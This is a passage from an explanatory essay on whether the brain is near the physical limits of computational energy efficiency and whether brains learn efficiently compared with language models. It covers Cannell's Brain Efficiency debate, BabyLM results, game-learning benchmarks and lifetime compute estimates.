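Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that no practical computer could get close to that limit either, and that the brain should therefore be compared with a more realistic limit. He assumes that the brain runs on 10 watts, half the usual figure, and concludes that a computer of the same size doing the same work would need at least about a tenth as much power as the brain.

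He starts with reliability. Heat makes particles move at random, which can flip a bit unless enough energy holds it in place. Landauer's limit at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), a unit for very small energies. A switch that uses only this much energy gives the wrong result 49% of the time. At 0.1 eV it is wrong 1% of the time, and at 1 eV about once in 10²⁵ operations. At 1 eV, a chip with 10¹⁰ transistors, each switching a billion times a second, would make roughly one mistake every two weeks. On this reasoning, a reliable bit needs about 50 times Landauer's minimum energy.

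Most of the volume of both brains and chips is wiring. Cannell treats a wire as a row of pieces about a nanometre long, each of which uses one bit's worth of energy to pass the signal to the next. At 1 eV per piece, sending a bit costs about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). A lower voltage with complicated error correction might reduce this to 10. His figures imply about a billion metres of axons and dendrites in the brain, carrying an average of 10 bits a second:

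10 bits per second × 10¹⁸ nanometres × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt

Synapses also need energy. Cannell models a synapse as multiplying an incoming signal by the synapse's strength. The multiplication is analog, with the product represented by the amount of electric charge that crosses the synapse. The number of charged particles varies randomly by about its square root, so greater precision takes many more particles. A synapse needs around 256², or 65,000, particles to distinguish 256 levels, the precision of an 8-bit number.

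Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 particles at about 0.1 eV each, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵ joules per multiplication. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, all the synapses together need between 0.1 and 1 watt. He adds that a typical synapse moves about as many ions across its membrane as this calculation predicts.

The result depends heavily on assuming 8 bits, because each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of particles. Cannell cites measurements from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, that put the average synapse at around 5 bits. That would take only about 1,000 particles, a sixty-fourth as many. He defends the 8-bit figure by arguing that synapses vary, that the most precise ones use most of the energy, and that artificial networks need between 5 and 8 bits per connection to learn well, though fewer once trained.

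A smaller brain would have shorter wires and use less energy. Cannell estimates that the brain is probably about 10 times wider than it needs to be, and at most 100 times, but argues that it could not shrink because it would overheat. Each square metre of its surface already has to shed about 1,000 watts of heat, similar to the sunlight that falls on a square metre of ground. If the brain were a tenth as wide and used the same power, each square metre would have to shed 100 times as much, and Cannell calculates that the brain's temperature would reach about 1,180 kelvins, or 900°C.

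His formula describes an object that cools only by giving off radiation. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* objected that brains and chips lose little of their heat this way. Blood carries heat out of the brain, and fans or liquids carry it away from chips. Another reader calculated that water flowing at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could remove 400 megawatts. No animal could survive that, but a machine might use a milder version. Overheating may therefore explain the size of brains without setting the same limit for computers.

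Cannell explains the brain's slowness in a similar way. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, whereas chips run at about a billion cycles a second. A brain that worked a thousand times faster would need 10 kilowatts, and one that worked at the speed of a chip would need 10 megawatts. An animal with 10 watts of power does better with a huge, slow memory than with a small, fast one. A computer connected to the electricity grid can draw more power, so its designers do not have to make the same choice.

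### Objections to the energy limits

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit, and Cannell argued against this claim in 2023. DaemonicSigil's reply to Cannell, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes his figures for reliability, synapses and wires.

On reliability, DaemonicSigil points out that the energy that holds a bit in place differs from the energy lost when a computer erases it. A computer could in principle recover and reuse most of the holding energy. Only kT ln 2 has to turn into heat, however reliable the bit is, so the factor of 50 does not apply.

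The analog synapse is also only one way to multiply. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes at least about 0.32 eV. Cannell's synapse needs more than 10,000 times as much. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each, which is about 400,000 times the digital minimum and close to Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude.

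Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, whether through a wire or by other means. DaemonicSigil notes that a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconductors can also carry signals with very little loss.

Cannell answered that he had only meant conventional computers, which turn the whole energy of a bit into heat each time they erase it. Brains and all of today's ordinary chips work this way. Reversible computers, which recover the energy, might never be practical at room temperature, and almost nobody is working on them. He also said that the 0.32 eV figure ignores the many parts and wires in a real digital multiplier. But when another commenter called his shorthand misleading, he agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

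Cannell has some support from Wolpert, who told Open Philanthropy that most of today's statistical physicists regard reversible computing as a non-starter. Wolpert also thinks it reasonable to presume that evolution has highly optimised the brain's energy use, because brains need so much energy. His remark about axons is compatible with this, since evolution could have made axons about as energy-efficient as living cells allow, even though a different kind of wire could do the same job with less energy.

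Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human axons may already be at or near the smallest size physics allows, so brains may be unable to gain speed and power by shrinking their parts as chips have. Computers don't have to be built from axons, so this limit need not apply to them.

Yudkowsky raised a simpler objection in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. To pass on one spike, a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules and then takes them back up, and thousands of ions enter the cell and have to be pumped out again. None of these steps recovers its energy. He could not see how such a process could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the physical limit.

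Cannell replied that a synapse would obviously be very wasteful if it handled only one bit at a time, but that it does much more. It stores a connection strength, multiplies the signal by it, adjusts it during learning, and amplifies the result enough to travel further. Yudkowsky answered that this still did not explain why the work needed so many molecules and ions. Cannell's explanation is that analog multiplication needs them, which is convincing only if a synapse has to work in analog form. That may be true of living tissue, but a machine can multiply digitally instead.

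### The prize and the argument about wires

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was impressed by Cannell's analysis but could not judge it himself, offered the $250 prize in April 2023. He promised to reward entries that advanced the technical debate, whichever side they supported. The debate drew more than 100 detailed comments, and most of the technical disagreement came to focus on wires.

Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, set out his objections in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. He agrees with DaemonicSigil that the thermodynamic minimum for sending a bit from one place to another is zero, and explains why real chips use so much more. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of only about 0.7 millivolts can travel along a wire without random noise drowning it out. Chips use the higher voltage for both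 jobs because it is simpler. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so signals at 500 millivolts lose about

(500 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 500,000

times as much energy as they need to. Byrnes rounds this to six orders of magnitude.

Chips could avoid the loss if they had switches that worked at about a millivolt, or tiny converters that raised the voltage just before each transistor. Byrnes describes several designs, including a microscopic lever that closes a circuit by touching a contact. A transistor controls single electrons, but a lever could carry the charge of hundreds, so a much lower voltage could move it. Some of these approaches have worked in laboratories. Byrnes doubts that manufacturers will soon put billions of such parts on a chip, but he sees no law of physics that would prevent it.

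He also rejects modelling a wire as a row of separate bits. When a chip slowly raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole wire at once. No part of the wire copies a bit from the part before it, so Landauer's limit does not apply to each nanometre separately. Another commenter looked up the papers Cannell took his model from. The papers describe how a signal spreads from one switch to several others in an extremely dense chip, and they use a different formula for long wires.

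One prize-winner tested the model on an existing cable. An engineer who sends a one-watt signal through 100 metres of a particular coaxial cable loses 0.906 watts as heat. By the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the cable can carry up to 160 billion bits a second:

0.906 watts ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits per second × 10⁵ millimetres) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

Cannell's lower figure was 10 femtojoules, well over 100 times as much. The calculation is for an ideal receiver, and the cable is far too thick to fit inside a chip. But the calculation still shows that the energy needed to send a bit depends on the wire's design and has no fixed minimum per nanometre.

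Cannell said he regretted using the word "fundamental" and instead described a trade-off between size, speed and energy, in which thicker wires waste less energy but take up more room. By his estimate, the thinnest axons use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. Insulated axons use about 5 × 10⁻²¹, similar to the copper wires in chips. Evolution and engineers worked with different materials, so he takes the similar results as evidence that the trade-off is hard to avoid. But Byrnes's calculation for wires at 500 millivolts also comes out close to the figures for real chips, and it involves no such limit. The match between Cannell's predictions and actual chips therefore isn't evidence for his model over Byrnes's.

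In July 2023 Gietelink Oldenziel announced the results in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. He gave $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, Ege Erdil and the commenter spxtr, using money from Cannell and one other contributor. He had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, but had become "much more skeptical" and thought the model of wires was probably invalid. He still thought many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers were sensible. Neither Cannell nor Byrnes had persuaded the other.

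These objections refute Cannell's claim that physics rules out a computer much more efficient than the brain, but they do little to weaken his more modest claim that the brain is a good design for a slow computer made of cells and running on 10 watts.

### Energy per operation in brains and chips

Chips have been catching up with the brain in energy efficiency. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 9 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers, and draws about 1,000 watts. The table compares it with the older V100 and with the low, central and high ends of Carlsmith's range for a 20-watt brain.

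| System | Precision | Operations per joule | Joules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 16-bit | 3 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| B200 (2024) | 16-bit | 2 × 10¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| B200 (2024) | 4-bit | 9 × 10¹² | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | uncertain | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | uncertain | 5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | uncertain | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

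On the central estimate of how much the brain computes, it is about 22 times as efficient as the B200 at 16 bits and about 6 times as efficient at 4 bits. The 4-bit comparison may be fairer, since synapses seem to store about 5 bits. On the lowest estimate, the chip is already more efficient than the brain, and on the highest, the brain is more than 2,000 times as efficient as the chip at 16 bits. This uncertainty therefore matters much more here than the difference between successive generations of chips.

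The chip figures are also maximums, and fetching numbers from memory takes extra energy. Cannell calculates what this would cost for a network the size of the brain. Suppose a chip has to read 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths from memory 3 centimetres away:

10¹⁵ bits × (3 × 10⁷ nanometres) × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 3,000 joules

A computer that fetched every connection strength in a brain-sized network from memory 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts on moving data alone. The brain stores each connection strength at the synapse that uses it, so only the neurons' signals have to travel, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of those. Engineers can reduce the energy use per copy by running many copies of a network together, so that each strength they fetch serves all the copies. Cannell estimated in 2022 that 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network using about a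 kilowatt per copy, which is 100 times the power he assumes the brain uses.

Comparisons of total energy use often make machines look much less efficient than brains. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) states that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems to learn and adapt over a lifetime. But total energy use depends on both how efficiently a system learns and how efficient its hardware is.

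### What the electricity would cost

Even a machine that used far more power than a brain could be cheap to run. At 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts, it would draw 20 kilowatts. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to

20 kilowatts × $0.10 = $2 per hour

Byrnes used the same factor of 1,000 to argue that energy efficiency hardly matters for AGI, since the electricity would still cost well under his local minimum wage. He expects the world to run out of chips long before it runs out of power for them. Even the 300 kilowatts in Cannell's example, with no sharing between copies, would cost only $30 an hour. Energy would be a serious obstacle for a machine that used a million times as much power as a brain, because its electricity would cost $2,000 an hour.

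These figures leave out the price of the chips and the energy used in training. They also assume that the machine works about as fast as a person. A slower machine would need more hours of electricity to do the same work.

Cannell largely agreed with Byrnes, but gave two cases where energy does matter. A robot has to carry its own power supply. Energy also limits how many AGIs could run at once. He put the world's power production at less than 5 terawatts, which would support at most 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each, even if people used electricity for nothing else. That would limit AGI's effect on the world, but it doesn't affect whether AGI is possible.

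A reader of *Brain Efficiency* compared brains and computers with birds and planes. A bird may fly further on each calorie, but jet fuel is plentiful, and a plane is the better way to get from New York to London quickly. Similarly, the brain can make close to the best possible use of scarce energy without being the best way to compute when energy is cheap.

### What would follow if Cannell were right

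Even if Cannell were right about energy, the number of operations AGI needs would remain open. Another reader pointed out that Cannell takes the brain's operations as given and compares only the energy a machine would need to perform the same ones. Cannell replied that a conventional computer, at least, could not do everything the brain does with several orders of magnitude less energy. This reply relies on his separate arguments that the brain's circuits and ways of learning are also efficient, because the physics of wires and synapses cannot support it alone.

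Cannell mainly wanted to know how much better hardware could get after AGI arrives. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, chips that matched it could still improve by a factor of a million. At the rate of progress when he wrote, that would take about two decades, but AGI might design better chips and get there much sooner. This could produce a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it very quickly. If the brain is already near the limit, chips that match it will have little room left to improve, so progress after that would be slower.

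He also thought the graphics chips of 2021 were only one or two orders of magnitude from their own practical limits, and expected further shrinking to improve energy efficiency less than tenfold. Beyond that, he expected designs to become more like brains, with memory and processing in the same place.

This argument covers only one way for AI to improve after it reaches human level. Companies can also build more chips of the same kind, as a commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* pointed out. Cannell replied that this takes time, and that in 2023 Nvidia was not yet making a million high-end graphics chips a year. Software can also improve, and a limit on energy per operation doesn't prevent that. Cannell acknowledges that his case for the efficiency of the brain's software is softer and less quantitative than his case about hardware.

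Cannell's physics also gives a reason to expect that AGI needs only a modest amount of computing. If every multiplication in the brain uses at least 10⁻¹⁵ joules, then 10 watts can power at most 10¹⁶ a second. That would rule out Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s and mean that a few large chips could match the brain's arithmetic. Cannell wrote in 2022 that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized model in about a month, on about 1,000 graphics chips, for around $1 million. He thought researchers lacked knowledge of the right algorithms. If his critics are right that a multiplication can use far less energy, the upper limit on the brain's computing is much higher, but that does not set a minimum for AGI.

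## Whether brains are inefficient learners

The claim that brains learn inefficiently may refer to how much experience they need or how many operations they use, and it could be true of one but not the other. A language model reads thousands of times as much text as a person, so brains seem to learn language from far less data. But by Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain uses about as many operations while a person grows up as one well-known language model used in training.

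The argument that training AGI takes at least as much computation as a person's brain does in a lifetime depends on how many operations the brain uses to learn, rather than how many examples it needs. A learner can need few examples and still do a great deal of computing on each.

### Words heard and words read

Children are exposed to between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to an estimate cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). At that rate, a person hears 60 to 210 million words by the age of 30. Reading for an hour a day at 250 words a minute adds about 110 million over 20 years, for a total of roughly 170 to 320 million.

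Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built in 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion words, according to the website of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. (Strictly, the figure counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) That is well over 10,000 words for each one that a 13-year-old has heard, and more than 4,000 for each one that the 30-year-old has heard or read. Even someone who read without sleeping for 80 years would get through only about 10 billion words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) still puts the gap at orders of magnitude.

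These numbers overstate the brain's advantage if the extra text made the models more knowledgeable than any person, as it clearly did in some subjects. A fairer test is to give a model as few words as a child gets and see what it learns.

### Models trained on a child's share of text

The BabyLM competition limits training text to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. In the 2025 round, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on the BLiMP grammar test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers the correct one of two nearly identical sentences. So a network can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a teenager has heard.

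The same models did worse at understanding. On GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, they scored below both people and the large Llama model. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, they stayed within a few points of 50%, the score expected from guessing. In a paper that won an award from Charpentier and colleagues, models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children on the unspoken rules of conversation, such as being relevant.

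Increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words helped only a little, raising the best average score on the language tasks from 58.3 to 63.0. The higher score came from a version of the previous year's winner, which no new entry in that track beat.

Children and language models also differ in how much language they need before they can learn from a few examples. Large language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their instructions without changing their weights. The organisers wanted to test the small models this way but found that the models couldn't do it reliably. Earlier research suggests that the necessary circuits form only after a network has seen 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need more than 350 years to hear that many, yet children learn from a few examples long before they start school.

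*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the competition's first round, credits the most consistent gains in learning from limited text to new network designs, new training objectives, careful preparation of the text and searches for better settings. Many teams have tried a curriculum, which presents easy material before hard material, but this has rarely been among the best methods. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track trained its network to fill in hidden words, and chose to hide the ones the network was worst at predicting.

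The competition's rules limit words but not operations, so *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) considers it a useful benchmark for learning from limited data. Recursive transformers pass text through the same layers several times, which adds computing per word without adding weights. Entrants in 2024 also got better results by going over the same text more often. This gave teams with more computers an advantage, so the organisers limited entrants to ten passes. Under that limit, teams that used more operations did not do noticeably better in the two text-only tracks. Extra computing can therefore replace some experience, but how the program uses it matters more than the amount.

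The 2026 BabyLM round keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

### Learning unfamiliar games

Experience is easier to count in games, because a researcher can record every move. Early game-playing programs needed enormous amounts of practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, played 44 million games against itself to master chess. EfficientZero, a program from 2021, needed far less practice to play Atari video games well. After about two hours of play on each game, it beat, on average, the score of a human tester who had practised for about as long, though not on every game. EfficientZero learned to predict what would happen next and used its predictions to plan, so it did more computing on each moment of play.

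People still had a large advantage on unfamiliar games in 2025. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the typical participant solved nine of ten new games within ten lives. A standard reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error, solved no levels. Agents based only on a language model never solved more than one level per game. But the researchers' program, which built explicit theories of each game's rules, solved all ten games.

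Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, had caught up with typical human players by May 2026. In *Reason to Play* (2026), people solved an average of 76% of the levels and needed a median of 73 steps to reach their first win. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 87%, and the best models needed about as many steps as people did.

The change was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come with no instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November.

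The score depends on how many actions a player takes, so it measures sample efficiency. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had tested around 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. Its stricter original standard was the second-best of ten first-time players.

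The score doesn't count the computing a player does between actions. The test run in which Astra beat the median person on 96% of levels cost $17,332. For that money, ARC Prize could have paid people to attempt about 1,350 games, before bonuses. Most of a participant's fee pays for their time, and the energy a brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Prices are only a rough guide to the number of operations, but they suggest that Astra learned from less experience than people by doing far more computing.

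An agent's score also depends on how it stores its experience. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and up to 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for preserving its earlier reasoning.

People keep some advantages in games designed to mislead. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with strange hidden rules. In one, players get promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. Each player attempted a game five or ten times.

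| Player | Peak score | Average score | Improvement per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, top 1 by peak score | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| People, top 5 by peak score | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.3 |

The best human result peaked higher and improved faster than any agent's. But Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher average, and both it and GPT-6 Astra had higher peaks than the top five people taken together. People tried a wider range of strategies and repeated themselves less. Agents sometimes generalized from a single failure and then avoided combinations that would have worked. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) similarly found that language agents' gains from repeated play were noisier and less durable than people's.

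The best AI systems now learn new tasks from about as little experience as an ordinary person needs, and sometimes less, but only after reading far more than any person has. People also bring years of earlier learning to a new task, though much less of it comes from text.

The games also give a reason to think that a learner could need less experience than brains do. In one game from *Language and Experience* that required players to test combinations of objects, a quarter of the people worked systematically and were about as efficient as the researchers' program. Another 40% solved fewer than two of the four levels. If people with similar brains differ this much, the typical brain can't be learning as efficiently as possible.

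### A lifetime of operations

On Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in the first 30 years of life (10⁹ seconds). Byrnes points out in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, although they haven't spent every minute of their lives learning efficiently. Counting only 15 years would halve the total, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about the brain's speed. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives 30-year totals from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

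Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, so its training took about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

| | Person aged 30 | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Words or tokens | about 3 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Operations | 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ |
| Operations per word or token | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹¹ |

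Chinchilla needed thousands of times as much text as a person but slightly fewer operations, because the brain did thousands of times as much computing per word. The brain was also handling sight, movement and sleep during those 30 years, so not all its operations went into learning from words.

Chinchilla and a person learned different things, so similar totals don't make them equally efficient. Chinchilla learned more facts than a person does but could not do most of a person's intellectual work. Nobody knows how much more training the same method would have needed to produce a model that could, so the estimate that language models are about 100,000 times less compute-efficient than people could still be right.

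### Raising an engineer and employing one

Byrnes also noticed that brains and language models differ in how much computing they need for learning relative to working. By the time someone is a competent 20-year-old engineer, their brain has done about 20 times as much computing as it will do in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes had no good explanation for the gap except that the algorithms are different.

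Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. A brain does about as much computing in a year of childhood as in a year of work, so its ratio is just the number of years it spends learning. A language model uses about two operations per weight for each token when it runs and six when it trains. The number of weights cancels out:

training ÷ one year of running = 3 × training tokens ÷ tokens handled in a year

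At ten tokens a second, a model processes about 3 × 10⁸ tokens a year. Training Chinchilla therefore took about 14,000 times as much computation as running it for a year at that speed. For that ratio to reach 300 million, a model would have to train on 3 × 10¹⁶ tokens, about 20,000 times as many as Chinchilla did. Karnofsky's figure is for a much larger system than any that existed at the time. Byrnes thought Karnofsky had extrapolated from the trend in language models.

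The ratio of 14,000 is high because Chinchilla takes little compute to run, not because it took a lot to train. Running it for a year takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The brain uses 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, about 700 times as many, which accounts for the whole difference between 14,000 and 20.

Byrnes concludes from the brain's low ratio that many people could afford to train an AGI from scratch if it could run on one gaming PC and its training took only 20 times as much computing as a year of running. This assumes that they know the brain's learning method or one as good.

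Ajeya Cotra, who used lifetime compute in a 2020 forecast of AI progress, thought a machine would probably need around 1,000 times as much. One of her reasons was that many models already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Byrnes replied that this is a fact about today's neural networks. A program that learned the way the brain does would presumably need as little experience as the brain.

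### Whether the brain is too big for what it experiences

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, gave a possible explanation for the brain's unusual balance between size and training data. His explanation relies on scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's performance from its size and the amount of training data. DeepMind's researchers found that, for a fixed number of operations, a language model performs best with about 20 training tokens per weight, which is the ratio they used for Chinchilla.

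Suppose each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as one weight, and each second of life as one training item. The brain would need

20 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁵ seconds

of experience, or about 60 million years. With ten items a second it would still need 6 million. In 30 years it gets only 10⁹ items, enough for a network of 50 million weights. On this view, the brain is about two million times too large for its experience. A larger network learns more from each example but does more computing on it, so brains save experience and waste operations. Animals can't live for millions of years, so evolution could not choose the cheaper balance of a smaller brain and a longer education.

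If this is right, engineers could match human learning with far fewer operations by using a smaller network and much more data. It would also explain why people know so little for the number of synapses they have. A commenter called AI_WAIFU similarly suggested to Byrnes that the brain uses far more connections than its knowledge requires, partly to learn from less data and partly to cope with unreliable neurons.

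Byrnes thinks there is probably some truth in Shulman's explanation but doubts that it is most of the answer. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he gives three reasons:

- The brain's memory capacity is probably much smaller than the argument needs. At one byte per weight, his limit of 100 gigabytes corresponds to 10¹¹ weights. With one item a second, the ideal education would then last about 60,000 years. That is still far longer than a life, so this objection shrinks the mismatch without removing it.
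- People's skills often level off. If lack of experience were what held people back, they should keep improving for as long as they practised. Ageing makes this evidence hard to read.
- The cortex probably learns so differently from a language model that the same scaling laws would not apply even approximately.

The scaling laws themselves give another reason for doubt. DeepMind's researchers fitted this formula to their results, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens:

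prediction error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

Making the network larger shrinks only the middle term. Even an infinitely large network would need about 3 × 10¹¹ tokens to predict text as well as Chinchilla, roughly a quarter of what Chinchilla used. If brains followed this formula, their size could explain why they need four times less experience, but not several thousand times less. The brain must have some other advantage, such as a better way of learning or better data.

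The result also depends on what counts as a training item. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain's storage roughly matches the information its senses take in over a lifetime, and that this is probably no coincidence. At 5 bits each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses could store around 10¹⁵ bits. At about a million bits a second, the senses would supply that much in 10⁹ seconds. If each of those bits counts as an item, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses gets ten items per synapse, which is close to Chinchilla's ratio, so it is no longer too large.

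However, sensory bits are highly repetitive, since most of what a person sees was also there a moment before. The right number of items is somewhere between one and a million per second, but nobody knows where. Cannell also cites as evidence that large brains evolved separately in primates, whales and elephants, each time with a lifespan of 40 years or more. This would make sense if a large brain needs a long time to fill with what it learns.

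### Hinton's argument about connections

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, has suggested that artificial networks may learn better than brains. In a *60 Minutes* interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot "knows far more than you do". He took this as a sign that chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

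Hinton compares knowledge per connection, which differs from both sample efficiency and compute efficiency. A chatbot could do well on his measure simply because it was trained on thousands of times as much text as a person encounters. The BabyLM results support this explanation, since artificial networks trained on only as much language as a child hears learn grammar but hardly any facts about the world. They store a lot of knowledge per connection only when they are trained on a lot of text.

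The comparison also treats all the brain's connections as if they stored facts, but many of them control movement or process what a person sees. Brains also need many copies of connections that an artificial network can reuse. In Byrnes's example, hundreds of thousands of small columns in the visual cortex each have to learn separately to detect edges. If a machine can avoid this duplication, Hinton may be right that it needs fewer connections than a brain, even if its learning method is no better.

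Other replies to Hinton concern the quality of human experience. Children see, touch and hear the things that words refer to, which may be why they need so few words. Attempts to reproduce this have not worked well so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no team that trained on pictures as well as text did better than the organisers' own models. The only entry with pictures in 2025 also did worse. But the competition supplied its pictures already processed, which probably limited what the networks could learn from them, and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for surroundings that a child can act on.

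Children also choose what to learn. They ask questions, pick things up and repeat whatever surprises them, while a language model usually gets its text in an order that doesn't depend on what it has already learned. The 2025 method that hid the hardest words is a simple step towards choosing what to learn. In another track that year, small models wrote text and learned from a larger model's feedback. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that learning from this feedback was not yet as effective as training on ordinary text.

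Byrnes also replies that people's strength is working out how to do something they have never done before, which has little to do with how many facts they store. He wrote that in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games have since weakened the argument. It still holds for the small BabyLM models, which learn the forms of language well but can't reliably use a few examples to do something new.

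### Evolution as earlier training

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If evolution counts as training, then producing a human mind took far more experience and computation than one lifetime's, and comparing a child with a network that starts from random weights is unfair.

How much evolution could have taught the brain depends on how much the genome can hold. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so each letter carries two bits:

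3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 750 megabytes

Recording the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each would take about 60 terabytes, more than 80,000 times what the human genome can hold. The genome also has to encode the rest of the body. It is too small to specify a finished network or the facts and skills an adult has learned.

The genome can pass on general instructions, such as how to grow each part of the brain, which regions to connect, when each region should mature, and how synapses should change with experience. It can also specify what a baby finds rewarding or interesting. A podcast discussion summarised by StationLM divides the brain into a cortex that learns about the world and older structures with built-in rewards that steer it. The right rewards could greatly reduce the experience a baby needs to learn. For example, a baby that is drawn to faces and voices doesn't have to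 discover that people are worth attending to.

Some complete skills would fit in the genome too. The sprinting robot's policy had 471,970 weights, which take up less than 2 megabytes. Many animals inherit such skills. A foal, for example, can stand and walk within hours of birth.

Evolution can't have prepared people specifically for reading or algebra, however, because writing is only about 5,000 years old. Children still learn both with far less practice than a comparable network trained from scratch needs. Whatever they inherit that helps them must therefore be fairly general, such as a good learning method or a tendency to look for causes.

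Byrnes compares the genome with the code that engineers write to train a network, rather than with the trained network. Evolution then corresponds to the research that produced the code, including the failed experiments. People leave that research out when they report the operations used to train a language model, so it is consistent to leave evolution out of a person's lifetime compute. The comparison also suggests that engineers would not have to repeat evolution's search, although forecasters have used estimates of evolution's total computation as a guide to what AGI might take.

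People disagree about how hard it would be to write code as good as the genome's. Some think evolution has filled the brain with so much finely tuned machinery, including a learning method refined over millions of lifetimes, that programmers will take a long time to match it. Byrnes mostly rejects this. He accepts that some of the brain's design is intricate, such as the layout of its networks and the settings that control learning, but thinks a small team could find good enough values by trial and error.

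## Whether engineered software can do the same work with less

Language models now produce text with a small fraction of the operations that a brain probably performs in the same time, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. The models can't yet do everything people do, so they don't show that AGI needs less computing than a brain. But they cast doubt on the claim that no program could do the brain's work with far fewer operations, and the argument for a minimum set by the brain depends on that claim.

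### Evolution as a designer

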